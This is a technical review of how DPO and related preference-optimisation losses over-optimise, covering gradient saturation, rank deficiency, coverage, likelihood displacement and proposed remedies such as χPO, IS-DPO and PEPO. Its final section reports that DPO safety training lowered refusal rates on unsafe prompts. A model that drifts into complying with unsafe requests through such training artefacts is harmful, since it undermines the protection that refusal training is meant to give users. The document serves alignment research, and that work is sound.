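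Reliance on length doesn't fit the pattern of decline across constraints either, since the tightly constrained runs had the highest $R^2$ but declined least. It fits the comparison across model sizes better, where the 1B model had the highest $R^2$ and began to decline almost at once.

The runs with a length penalty are a more direct test. The penalised 2.8B models had higher win rates once the comparison corrected for length, but they still got worse at high KL, as did Nguyen and colleagues' length-penalised runs. Length may be one of the features that DPO exaggerates, but penalising it doesn't prevent the decline.

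### How quickly the push weakens

DPO's push towards a wider margin does fade as the margin grows. Since the loss equals $\log(1+e^{-\beta\Delta})$, its derivative is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}}{\partial\Delta} = -\beta\,\frac{e^{-\beta\Delta}}{1+e^{-\beta\Delta}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta).$$

To find the margin at which the push becomes negligible, choose a small threshold τ (not the τ in Azar and colleagues' loss) and set $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta) = \tau$. This gives $1 + e^{\beta\Delta} = \beta/\tau$, and so

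$$\Delta = \frac{\ln(\beta/\tau - 1)}{\beta}.$$

With τ = 0.01 the results are:

| β | Push at the start (β/2) | Margin at which the push falls to 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.025 | 27.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 22.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 7.8 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 4.6 |

With a larger β, the push starts stronger but fades at a much smaller margin. This fading is how β restrains DPO in practice, because training never computes a KL penalty on the policy's own responses. The push weakens only gradually, so at β = 0.1 and a margin of 22 it still has a fifth of its initial strength.

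The formula also implies that if β is at or below 2τ, the push is no greater than the threshold from the start, so the policy hardly moves. The margin reached is therefore largest at an intermediate β, about 4.6τ.

Kruzhilov (2026) derived this formula in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* and tested it on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, mostly using plain gradient descent over several epochs. The initial gradient was proportional to β to within about 2% over a twentyfold range. The final KL divergence was 0.83 per token at β = 0.002 and 0.54 at β = 0.01, but it stayed low when β was very small. A threshold of about $6\times10^{-4}$ fitted the results. So, contrary to the usual reading, a smaller β doesn't always let the policy move further.

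In another comparison, Kruzhilov halved β and doubled the learning rate. The two runs had nearly identical validation losses, but their KL divergences differed by a factor of about three and their win rates by about 14 percentage points. The loss depends only on the product of β and the margin Δ, so halving β and doubling Δ leaves it unchanged.

Most DPO training uses optimisers such as Adam, which divide each update by the recent size of the gradient. This largely cancels the factor β in the gradient, and Kruzhilov estimates that the cancellation is almost complete for β between 0.01 and 0.2. Rafailov and colleagues used RMSProp, which rescales updates in a similar way, so a small β probably didn't slow their training. The same rescaling should offset a slow, general fall in $\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$. If so, the policy can keep changing at nearly full speed even when the gradient from a typical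 pair has shrunk, which would fit the continued rise in KL in their experiment.

### What happens to the push within one epoch

*LSC-DPO* (Qu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tracked $\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$ during single-epoch runs with 8-billion-parameter Llama and Qwen models. On the Anthropic dialogues, the value started near one half, fell gradually and then levelled off, which means the average margin on new pairs had nearly stopped growing. Conflicting labels could have caused this, but so could the learning rate, which decreased over the epoch.

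On another dataset, UltraFeedback, they also recorded the norm of the whole gradient for Llama3-8B with β = 0.01. Their averages after step 83 imply that $\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$, which scales the gradient, had fallen by about a fifth, from 0.5 to about 0.39. This corresponds to a margin of roughly 46. Over the same period the average gradient norm tripled, from 30 to 90, presumably because the margin had become more sensitive to changes in the weights. Saturation did not slow training down, at least in this run.

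Qu and colleagues then tried to stop the push from fading. Their method lowers β when the average βΔ in a batch rises above a target of 0.4 and raises β when the average falls below it, which keeps $\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$ near 0.40. On the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, the length-controlled win rate, which corrects for judges' preference for long answers, rose from 19.2% with ordinary DPO to 22.7% for Llama, and from 17.2% to 22.1% for Qwen. Schedules that moved β between the same two values at a preset pace reached at most 20.3% for Llama.

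This seems to contradict the view that DPO pushes margins too far, since maintaining the push should have made the models worse. But lowering β also shrinks the gradient directly, and the average gradient norm was lower with the paper's method (73 rather than 90), so the updates may have been gentler in some respects even though the push faded less. The results also cover only the end of the epoch, so an earlier checkpoint could have been better with either method.

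Their comparison of ordinary DPO runs is harder to reconcile with this view. The length-controlled win rate was 6.8% before preference training. After it, the rate was 19.2% at β = 0.01 (the weakest constraint), 8.7% at β = 0.1 and 6.6% at β = 0.8. Even if the β = 0.01 run declined during the epoch, it ended with a far larger improvement than the tightly constrained runs ever reached.

### Testing the view with IPO and SLiC

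If excessive margins cause the decline, losses with a finite target should prevent it. In the 2024 experiment, IPO and SLiC both had their target at 1/β, but they treat a pair differently on the way to the target and beyond it. For β = 0.1, where the target is 10, this is the push on a pair as a share of its initial strength:

| Margin Δ | DPO | IPO | SLiC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
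| 5 | 76% | 50% | 100% |
| 15 | 36% | −50% | 0% |
| 30 | 9% | −200% | 0% |

Negative values mean that the loss pulls the margin back.

The model declined less with IPO than with DPO, as expected from Azar and colleagues' argument, though perhaps only because IPO changed the model less. SLiC stops pushing on a pair once the margin reaches the target, yet the model declined with SLiC much as it did with DPO. This is evidence against the idea that the harm comes from DPO continuing to push on pairs that already have enough margin.

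One defence of this view is that many pairs may never reach SLiC's target, which is 100 at β = 0.01. The average margin of about 46 in Qu and colleagues' DPO run suggests this. SLiC would then have kept pushing those pairs' margins up at full strength throughout the runs that declined most. Another defence is that SLiC never reduces a margin that has passed the target. Updates on pairs still short of the target can carry other pairs well beyond it, and only IPO would correct this. Recording how many pairs had passed the target when the win rate peaked would show which defence, if either, is right.

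Even so, a finite target doesn't reliably produce a better model. In Qu and colleagues' comparison on AlpacaEval 2, Llama3-8B scored 8.6% with IPO and 10.1% with SLiC, compared with 19.2% with DPO. They also retested publicly released Llama3-8B checkpoints on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The model scored 26.4% before preference training, 16.3% after DPO, 13.4% after IPO and 7.7% after SLiC. These results give no sign that limiting the margin protected the models, but they are little evidence of when any decline began, because each method is represented by one finished checkpoint and the same checkpoints had done better than the starting model on other benchmarks.

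One reason may be that the margin is the wrong thing to limit. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO, like DPO, controls only the ratio between the probabilities of the two responses, so a policy can meet IPO's target exactly and still move far from where it started.

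## The view that the loss leaves other responses uncontrolled

Preference pairs carry no information about the responses they leave out. If training moves probability to those other responses, the loss is the same whether they are good or bad. Rafailov and colleagues give this as their main explanation for the decline. They argue that many policies fit the pairs equally well, including some that mostly produce out-of-data responses, which appear in no pair for their prompt.

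### What the pairs leave open

To see how much freedom the pairs leave, list every response the model could give to every prompt, and let $h$ be the vector of their log-ratios. Each pair $i$ has a *query vector* $q_i$, with +1 in the position of the preferred response, −1 in the position of the rejected one and 0 everywhere else. The product $q_i^\top h$ is the pair's margin, so the total loss is

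$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i g\big(\beta\, q_i^\top h\big),$$

where $g$ is the function that distinguishes DPO, IPO and SLiC (for DPO, $-\log\sigma$).

The query vectors form the rows of a matrix $Q$, with one row per pair and one column per response. Any change $u$ to the log-ratios that satisfies $Qu = 0$ leaves every margin, and therefore the loss, unchanged. These changes form the null space of $Q$.

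This null space is very large. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about $10^{235}$ possible summaries of 50 tokens, while 92,000 pairs can fix at most 92,000 independent combinations of log-ratios. The only other constraint is that the probabilities for each prompt sum to 1. Rafailov and colleagues call this shortage of constraints rank deficiency.

They state the consequence as a proposition, adapted from *Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023), which had made the argument for a related loss. The loss has infinitely many minima that put probability on out-of-data responses, provided that two conditions hold:

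- Some non-zero change to the log-probabilities of the stored responses alone leaves every margin unchanged.
- Every prompt has at least one out-of-data response.

The proof starts from any minimum, lowers the probability of at least one stored response without changing the margins, and then adjusts the probabilities of responses outside the data until all the probabilities sum to 1 again.

Their example has one prompt, three responses and two contradictory labels, "1 beats 2" and "2 beats 1". Suppose the reference policy makes responses 1 and 2 equally likely. The total DPO loss is $-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta) - \log\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$, which is smallest at $\Delta = 0$, where it equals $2\log 2 \approx 1.386$. The policy (0.5, 0.5, 0), which never writes response 3, has this margin. But so does (0.001, 0.001, 0.998), and so does $(\varepsilon, \varepsilon, 1-2\varepsilon)$ for any positive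 $\varepsilon$ up to one half. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the policy approaches (0, 0, 1), which always writes the response that no rater has seen. (Rafailov and colleagues list (0, 0, 1) itself as a minimum. Strictly it is only a limit, because both log-ratios are then minus infinity and the margin is undefined.)

Every preference dataset meets the first condition, although they consider it the harder one to meet and offer conflicting labels as a way to meet it. Lowering the log-probabilities of both responses in a pair by the same amount leaves their margin unchanged, whatever the label. If a prompt has several pairs, lowering the log-probabilities of all its stored responses equally leaves every margin unchanged.

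Conflicting labels also matter because they give DPO a finite minimum. With only the label "1 beats 2", DPO has no minimum, so a proposition about minima would apply to nothing. IPO and SLiC have a minimum even without conflicting labels, so a single pair is enough for them.

The loss therefore leaves other responses uncontrolled in more cases than the proposition suggests, so this freedom is also present in runs that go well. It exists from the first step, and new pairs can only reduce it, so it can't by itself explain why quality first rises and then falls.

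### Why training need not reach a bad optimum

Even when a loss has many minima, training may still reach a good one. In the example with contradictory labels, the reference policy is already a minimum. The gradients from the two labels cancel there, so training on both together would never move the policy away from it.

With the single label "1 beats 2", training does move, but not necessarily towards response 3. Take the simplest possible model, with one adjustable score (a *logit*) for each response and probabilities proportional to the exponentials of these scores. Each DPO step raises the score of response 1, lowers that of response 2 by the same amount and leaves that of response 3 alone. Starting from (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), a margin of 5 gives about (0.954, 0.006, 0.039). Response 3 has fallen from 20% to 4%, even though policies with the same margin exist in which it has almost all the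 probability. (It can gain if the rejected response started out much likelier than the preferred one.)

A language model has no separate score for each response, so an update on one pair also changes the probabilities of responses that appear in no pair. How those probabilities change depends on how the network generalises, which the proposition doesn't establish. It also doesn't show that gradient descent reaches a bad solution within one epoch.

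Moving probability outside the data can sometimes help. The best summary of a post, for example, may well be one that nobody has written yet. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the best response is missing from the data but shares features with responses in the data. DPO can then raise the best response's probability while lowering that of both the preferred and the rejected responses. Without shared features, DPO may raise the probability of poor responses instead. Rafailov and colleagues likewise accept that some movement outside the data may be necessary, but argue that too much does harm.

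### An experiment with 27 possible responses

To see where the probability goes, Rafailov and colleagues built a problem small enough to track every response. The model makes three choices in a row, each from three actions, which gives 27 possible sequences. They fine-tuned a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one step at a time, on three demonstrated sequences. They then trained it on a single preference between two of those sequences, using DPO, IPO and SLiC with β at 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5.

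With all three losses, a substantial share of the probability moved to sequences outside the pair, mostly to a few of them. The probability of the two sequences in the pair could fall a long way. The pattern was similar at all three values of β.

The DPO runs were noisy. One run at β = 0.1 seemed to leave much of the probability on the preferred sequence, so the researchers plotted three more with the same settings, which were also noisy. They saw similar noise with IPO and SLiC. They take this as a sign that the loss has many solutions, each with a different amount of probability outside the data. That is reasonable, but an unstable optimiser could produce the same noise. Repeating the runs with a smaller learning rate would help to distinguish the two explanations.

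This is the most direct evidence that training moves probability to responses the pairs don't constrain, but it has little bearing on how early that happens. With only one pair, every step after the first is a repeat, so the experiment resembles many epochs more than a quarter of one. The sequences also have no true quality, so the ones outside the pair that gained probability can't be called worse than the two in it.

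### Overrated tokens and a small β

Rafailov and colleagues also suggest a way in which errors about unseen text could spread. In reinforcement learning, a *Q-value* is an estimate of the total future reward after a given choice. One can read a language model's score for each possible next token, multiplied by β, as such an estimate. The value of a partly written response is then

$$V = \beta \log \sum_{\text{tokens}} e^{Q/\beta}.$$

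The sum includes every token in the vocabulary, even those that never follow this text in the data. If the model's estimate for one of them is too high, $V$ goes up, and so do the Q-values of the tokens leading to this point. Using some estimates to form others is called *bootstrapping*, and it is known to cause problems in offline reinforcement learning.

A small β makes the problem worse because $V$ then approaches the largest Q-value in the sum. Suppose ten tokens each have a true value of 1, but the model estimates one of them at 2. At β = 1 this error raises $V$ by only 0.16, because the other nine tokens dilute it. At β = 0.1 it raises $V$ by 0.77, and at β = 0.01 by 0.98, almost the full error.

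This fits the finding that runs with a small β tended to decline most. However, a small β also lets the policy move further from the reference, which could be a simpler explanation. In the 27-sequence experiment, β made little difference. The proposed mechanism also has a gap, because DPO never calculates $V$ or updates one Q-value from another. It only computes the probabilities of stored responses, and the Q-values are a way of describing the resulting policy. Rafailov and colleagues did not measure whether their models overrated unseen tokens, so the account remains a hypothesis.

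### How much the data must cover

Offline reinforcement learning describes these risks more precisely using *coverage*, a measure of how well the data represent the responses that a policy would write. Song and colleagues proved that DPO and IPO can't guarantee a good policy unless the reference policy covers every response that any candidate policy might write.

Their proof for DPO again uses three responses. The reference policy and the ideal policy both produce only the first two. Suppose the implicit rewards DPO has learned for these two are both too low by the same small amount $e$. The margin between them is still exactly right, because the errors cancel. But each of the two has only $e^{-e/\beta}$ times its ideal probability, and response 3 gets the rest. If $e = 0.05$, response 3 has 39% of the probability at β = 0.1 and over 99% at β = 0.01.

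In this construction the KL divergence is infinite because the reference policy assigns response 3 zero probability. A real language model assigns every response some probability, so its KL divergence might be very large but not infinite. Like the rank-deficiency argument, the proof shows that such a policy exists and fits the data, but not that training finds it.

RLHF needs less coverage because it samples from the current policy during training and penalises that policy's KL divergence from the reference policy. If the reward model's outputs lie between $-R$ and $R$, the final policy's divergence is at most $2R/\beta$, so the data only need to cover policies within that distance.

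Even so, a bound on KL still allows large changes. At a KL divergence of 25, a response that the policy writes half the time could be about $e^{50}$ times as likely as it was under the reference policy. The guarantee therefore weakens quickly as the policy moves away from the reference, which on this view could explain a rise followed by a fall. What the model has learned from the pairs may still apply to the responses it writes near the reference policy, but may not apply to those it writes further away.

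Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, measure coverage with a quantity called the concentrability coefficient:

$$C^\pi = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

It equals 1 if the policy matches the reference and grows as the policy favours responses that the reference rarely writes. (This assumes that the reference policy also wrote the responses in the data.)

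In an experiment by Barla and colleagues, three responses make up 4%, 93% and 3% of the data, and the second is the best. The coefficient is 1/0.93, or about 1.08, for a policy that always writes the best response, and 1/0.03, or about 33, for one that always writes the third. The number of comparisons that guarantees DPO a good result grows with the largest coefficient of any candidate policy, here 33, even though the best policy's coefficient is only 1.08. Theorists call the largest coefficient *all-policy concentrability* and the best policy's coefficient *single-policy concentrability*. For a language model that could in principle write any of $10^{235}$ summaries, all-policy concentrability is too large to be useful.

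*Pessimistic* methods can work with only single-policy coverage. They score each response by the low end of its plausible reward range. Suppose a rare response appears in three pairs and wins all three by luck. Its estimated reward is high but very uncertain, so a pessimistic method ranks it below a response with a slightly lower estimate but hundreds of comparisons behind it. This prevents a poorly covered response from winning merely because the data contain too little evidence against it.

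Huang and colleagues conclude that over-optimisation is at least partly a fault of the algorithms, not an unavoidable result of limited data. If they are right, a method that better controls responses outside the data should remove the decline. Several remedies test this prediction.

### Penalising what the model writes

Song and colleagues provide the most direct test with HyPO, a method that adds a KL penalty to DPO and estimates it by sampling from the policy during training. The penalty therefore acts on the model's own responses, including those that are not in the data. This sampling means HyPO is not purely offline, but the samples need no preference labels.

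On the Reddit summaries, one epoch of training gave these results, averaged over three seeds:

| Model and method | Win rate | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B, DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B, HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B, DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B, HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

The results for the 2.8B model are fairly convincing, but for the 1.4B model the difference in win rate is less than twice the standard deviation between seeds. In a separate test, training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback with DPO lowered its score on MT-Bench, a conversation benchmark, from 8.10 to 7.75, while training it with HyPO lowered the score only to 8.09.

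This supports the idea that ordinary DPO controls the model's own responses too weakly. But all these results are for finished models, so they don't show whether HyPO prevents a decline during the epoch. A larger β might also have kept DPO closer to the reference policy. Comparing the two methods at equal KL would show whether HyPO constrains the model in a better way or only more strongly.

### A stronger penalty on large increases

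Huang and colleagues kept training offline but added a χ² (chi-squared) penalty to the KL penalty. If a policy makes a response 1,000 times as likely, the response's term in the average is $\log 1000 \approx 6.9$ for the KL divergence and 1,000, up to a constant, for the χ² divergence. For rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the best policy under a KL penalty alone can make a response up to about $e^{10} \approx 22{,}000$ times as likely as before. Adding the χ² penalty lowers this limit to roughly 11 times.

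Their method, χ²-preference optimisation or χPO, needs only one changed line of code. Where DPO uses the logarithm of the ratio $z = \pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, χPO uses $z + \log z$:

| Ratio $z$ | DPO: $\log z$ | χPO: $z + \log z$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −4.6 | −4.6 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 12.3 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 104.6 |

A modest increase in the preferred response's probability is now enough to produce a large margin. Decreases below the reference probability count somewhat more than they do in DPO, but the extra amount is always less than 1.

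χPO's guarantee depends only on single-policy concentrability. For a given policy that one hopes to match, the shortfall in reward shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{C/n}$, where $C$ is that policy's coefficient and $n$ the number of comparisons. Halving the shortfall takes four times as much data.

χPO doesn't remove the freedom that Rafailov and colleagues describe. In their example with contradictory labels, responses 1 and 2 have equal ratios in every policy $(\varepsilon, \varepsilon, 1-2\varepsilon)$, so the χPO margin is zero and the loss is the same for all of these policies. χPO's protection comes from an added assumption that the implicit rewards of any two responses, whether or not they are in the dataset, differ by a limited amount. Suppose the limit is 2 and β = 0.1. A response with a reference probability of 0.01% could then rise to at most about 0.2% under χPO's formula, whereas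 with DPO's logarithm it could take almost all the probability. But training enforces a limit only on the pairs in the dataset, by clipping their margins. Whether other responses stay within the limit still depends on how the network generalises.

In the same paper, Huang and colleagues examine a popular alternative, which adds a supervised fine-tuning term to DPO. They show that it has no such guarantee unless the set of possible policies meets a convexity condition, which language models don't satisfy.

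### Reducing the weight of abandoned pairs

Nguyen and colleagues trace the problem to how DPO restrains the policy. For small margins, the DPO loss is approximately

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} \approx \log 2 - \frac{\beta\Delta}{2} + \frac{\beta^2\Delta^2}{8}.$$

The second term pushes margins up and the third pulls them back towards zero. If the responses come from the current policy, the average gradient of $\Delta^2$ points in the same direction as the gradient of the KL divergence, so the third term works as a KL penalty. In offline training the responses come from elsewhere, and the match gets worse as the policy moves away. In an example with four responses, the two gradients were closely aligned at a large β but could point in opposing directions at a small β, where the policy ends up further from the reference.

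Their remedy, which they call IS-DAAs (or IS-DPO when applied to DPO), multiplies each pair's loss by an importance weight:

$$w = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} \cdot \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}.$$

They cap the weight so that a few pairs can't dominate. (Their printed formula takes a maximum where a cap requires a minimum.)

A pair whose responses have log-ratios of +1 and −4 has a weight of $e^{-3}$, or about 5%. If the log-ratios are −6 and −11 instead, the margin is still 5, but the weight is $e^{-17}$, or about 0.000004%. The method therefore almost stops training on a pair once the policy no longer generates its responses.

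The average weight fell during training, and the researchers compare the effect to early stopping. With β = 0.01 on the Reddit summaries, the KL divergence levelled off at about 30. Of the earlier remedies they tried, only χPO also avoided over-optimisation at this β.

For dialogue and instruction-following they trained for one epoch with β = 0.05:

| Method | Win rate, Anthropic dialogues | Win rate, AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench score |
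|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 71.1% | 5.81% | 5.39 |
| χPO | 67.2% | 6.85% | 5.09 |
| IS-DPO | 74.0% | 6.33% | 5.44 |

IS-DPO did better than DPO on all three measures, though only slightly on the last two. χPO did worse than DPO on two of the three. So a method can prevent a decline under a very weak constraint without producing a better model under an ordinary one.

The success of IS-DPO is only moderate evidence that responses outside the data cause the decline. Importance weights add no information about those responses. They only reduce further training on pairs that the policy has become less likely to generate, which should help whether the harm comes from responses outside the data or from margins that are too wide. The benefit probably doesn't come only from an effect like early stopping, though, because at β = 0.1 IS-DPO moved further from the reference policy than the other methods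 and still had a higher win rate.

### Requiring several models to agree

χPO relies on the reference policy to indicate which responses the data cover. This often fails in practice, because other models wrote the responses. Barla and colleagues show the consequence in their three-response problem. When the reference policy matches the data, χPO does better than DPO. They then gave it a reference policy that writes the best response only 0.025% of the time, although this response still makes up 93% of the data. χPO now treated the best-documented response as the most uncertain and failed to choose it.

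Their own method, PEPO, estimates uncertainty from disagreement between models. It splits the pairs into separate parts and trains a DPO-style model on each. To reduce the computing resources needed, the models share one frozen network and differ only in small sets of added weights. When PEPO generates text, it scores each response by the lowest probability that any model gives it, apart from a correction for scale. For example, a response that three models give probabilities of 30%, 2% and 1% scores 1%, while one they give 40%, 50% and 45% scores 40%. PEPO is therefore unlikely to generate a response that only one model overrates.

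PEPO solved the three-response problem with either reference policy. For larger tests, Barla and colleagues trained models on UltraFeedback, whose responses come from many different language models, and compared the results with the models they had started from:

| Starting model | PEPO | χPO | DPO with fine-tuning term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8B | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral, 7B | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

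These are win rates at each method's best epoch. Ordinary DPO improved for the first few epochs and then fell sharply, while PEPO improved and then levelled off when it used enough models.

The theory behind PEPO provides little assurance at this scale. Its guarantee assumes that responses are unrelated to each other, and the data required grows with the square of the number of possible responses. The guarantee would also require at least about 3,800 models for 50-token summaries. The experiments used two to four models and combined their probabilities token by token, because combining them over whole responses was too slow.

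The exact method draws a response from one model and keeps it with a probability that depends on how likely the other models are to write it. The acceptance rate fell towards zero as training continued over more epochs. This means that models trained on different parts of the same dataset wrote increasingly different responses, as expected if the preference pairs leave much of the policy undetermined. But small differences at each token multiply over a long response, so the method would often reject responses even if the models were fairly similar.

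PEPO may also outperform DPO because each of its models has had fewer updates. With three models, each trains on a third of the pairs at the same batch size, so it takes a third as many steps per epoch. After six epochs, each model has had as many updates as DPO has after two, and it might not have reached its own decline yet. Plotting win rate against the number of updates, or against KL divergence, would test this. The published curves come from one seed, with checkpoints judged only once per epoch, so they can't show whether PEPO prevents a decline within the first pass.

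## The view that lowering rejected responses drags preferred ones down

During DPO training, preferred responses often become less probable along with the rejected ones. This can happen because the loss depends only on the difference between their log-ratios. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named this *likelihood displacement* and defined it as occurring when training lowers both the loss and the average log-probability of the preferred responses.

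The lost probability moves to other responses. The displacement is *benign* if those responses are as good as the preferred one, such as paraphrases of it, and *catastrophic* if they are much worse. This suggests another explanation for the decline: lowering the probability of rejected responses also lowers the probability of good responses that resemble them, and worse responses become more likely.

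### The squeezing effect

Part of the mechanism lies in the softmax, the function that turns a model's logits into probabilities. Suppose that three tokens, A, B and C, have probabilities of 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01, and that training pushes against C. Lowering the log-probability of C by gradient descent lowers its logit by 1 minus its probability and raises every other logit by that token's own probability. With a step of size 1, the logits change by +0.70, +0.29 and −0.99, which gives these probabilities:

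| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.01 |
| After one step | 0.783 | 0.215 | 0.002 |
| After three steps | 0.930 | 0.070 | 0.00006 |

C had only one percentage point to lose, but B loses 7.5 points in the first step. A gains the most because it was already the most likely, and most of that gain comes from B. Ren (2025) calls this the *squeezing effect* in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, a thesis that draws on a paper with Danica Sutherland. Repeated pushes of this kind concentrate the model's probability on its most likely continuation, whether or not that continuation is good.

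The effect depends on C starting out unlikely. If the step lowers A instead, the probabilities of A, B and C become 0.566, 0.423 and 0.011, so B becomes more likely. Squeezing should therefore be strongest when rejected responses contain many tokens that the policy is unlikely to generate.

But DPO always pushes up a preferred response while pushing down a rejected one. If two responses are identical up to some position and differ only in the token there, DPO raises the log-probability of one token and lowers that of the other in the same context. The softmax terms cancel, leaving a change of +1 to the preferred token's logit and −1 to the rejected token's. If B is preferred and C rejected, one step takes the probabilities of A, B and C to about 0.47, 0.53 and 0.002. The preferred token's probability always rises in this case, because no other logit increases by as much.

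After the first difference between two responses, their contexts differ, so the terms no longer cancel and squeezing can act on the rest of the rejected response. This can drag down the preferred response only because a neural network uses the same weights in every context. If each context had its own logits, squeezing the rest of the rejected response would not affect the preferred one.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) add in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* that the analysis of squeezing covers only a single update. They argue that applying it to a whole DPO run can mislead, because the push towards preferred responses changes the model at the same time.

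### How shared weights lower both responses

To see when shared weights cause displacement, take one small step on one pair. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities with respect to the model's weights. DPO moves the weights in the direction $g_w - g_l$, so the log-probability of the preferred response changes in proportion to

$$\|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l.$$

The first term comes from raising the probability of the preferred response and is always positive. The second is the side effect of lowering the probability of the rejected one. If the two responses depend on the weights in similar ways, $g_w \cdot g_l$ is positive, and when it exceeds $\|g_w\|^2$ the preferred response becomes less likely. The margin still grows, because it changes in proportion to $\|g_w - g_l\|^2$.

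In *DPO-Shift*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) measured this side effect for a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on test pairs from UltraFeedback. The product $g_w \cdot g_l$ was positive for 71.4% of the pairs, so lowering the rejected response does tend to pull the preferred one down. This figure doesn't show how often that pull outweighs the push upwards.

Razin and colleagues trace the effect to the last stage of the model. The network turns the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden vector. Each token in the vocabulary has its own list, called its output embedding, and the token's logit is the dot product of the two. When both responses are single tokens, DPO moves the hidden vector in the direction of the preferred token's embedding minus the rejected token's. This also raises the logit of any other token whose embedding points in that direction.

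In an invented example, "No" is preferred to "Never". Along the direction in which these two tokens differ, "Yes" lies at +1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −2. "No" minus "Never" is +1, so training moves the hidden vector in the positive direction, towards "Yes". If it moves by 2, the logits change by +2 for "Yes", −2 for "No" and −4 for "Never". Starting from 85% for "No", 10% for "Yes" and 5% for "Never", the model ends up with about 13% for "No", 86% for "Yes" and 0.1% for "Never". The margin between "No" and "Never" has grown by 2, which lowers the loss, but the model now favours the opposite answer, "Yes".

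Training also changes the output embeddings, and that part of the update always favours the preferred token. Displacement occurs when the change in the hidden vector has the larger effect.

### Training on a single token

Razin and colleagues found this behaviour in real models. They used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement, and fine-tuned each model for one epoch to give the preferred one-token answers. Then they ran DPO on a single prompt. These are some of their results, averaged over ten prompts, with the lowest probability reached during training:

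| Model | Preferred / rejected | Probability of preferred token | Gaining tokens with a different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No / Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No / Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure / Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes / No | 0.99 → 0.03 | none notable |

The almost total fall in the last row was benign because the probability moved to other spellings of the same word, such as "yes" without a capital. Displacement tended to be catastrophic when the preferred and rejected tokens had similar meanings. The researchers saw similar results with IPO, and also when they skipped the initial fine-tuning.

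Both tokens follow the same context here, so squeezing alone can't explain the falls, which must come through shared weights. The experiment also rules out some earlier explanations of displacement, such as long responses or interference between many training pairs. But each run repeats one pair many times, so the experiment doesn't show how soon displacement becomes harmful when every pair is new.

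### A score for finding the pairs responsible

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a score that predicts how much a pair will contribute to displacement. They call it the *centred hidden embedding similarity*, or CHES. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the hidden vectors at every position in the preferred response, and $H_l$ the same sum for the rejected one. Then

$$\text{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - \|H_w\|^2.$$

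This score has the same form as the condition on the gradients, but with the sign reversed and hidden vectors in place of gradients. A higher score means more displacement. The derivation treats hidden vectors as if training could adjust each one freely, and sets some coefficients to 1 because most are positive in practice.

To test the score, they used it to rank the pairs in UltraFeedback, took 512 pairs from each of five points in the ranking, and ran DPO on each group separately. In all the models they tried, the preferred responses' probability fell more in the groups with higher scores. In the groups with low scores, the preferred responses became more probable. Neither the edit distance between the two responses nor the similarity of their last hidden vectors predicted displacement.

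The score also depends strongly on length. For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, over 99% of the dot products between hidden vectors from different responses were positive. If all these dot products equalled a positive number $c$, the score would be $c \times \text{preferred length} \times (\text{rejected length} - \text{preferred length})$. A preferred response of 100 tokens and a rejected one of 150 would score $+5{,}000c$, and swapping them would give $-7{,}500c$. Ranking the pairs by length alone would show how much of the prediction comes from similarity in content.

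### Refusal training that reduced refusals

The clearest case of harm comes from safety training. Razin and colleagues started with Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most unsafe requests, and tried to make them refuse more. Each model wrote two responses to each unsafe prompt, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. The researchers treated refusals as preferred and used a reward model to break ties.

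DPO had the opposite effect. On the training prompts, Gemma's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so DPO was training the model to prefer one refusal to a similar one. As with "No" and "Never", probability moved from both to responses with the opposite meaning.

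This is strong evidence that DPO can leave a model worse than it started, even when the model itself wrote the training responses. It is harder to explain why training only on pairs of two compliant responses also lowered the refusal rate, since moving probability away from compliant responses should, if anything, make refusals more likely.

The researchers then kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected scores, and training on these raised the refusal rate. Adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss also prevented the fall, but raised the rate less. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but when they kept more, refusal rates fell again.

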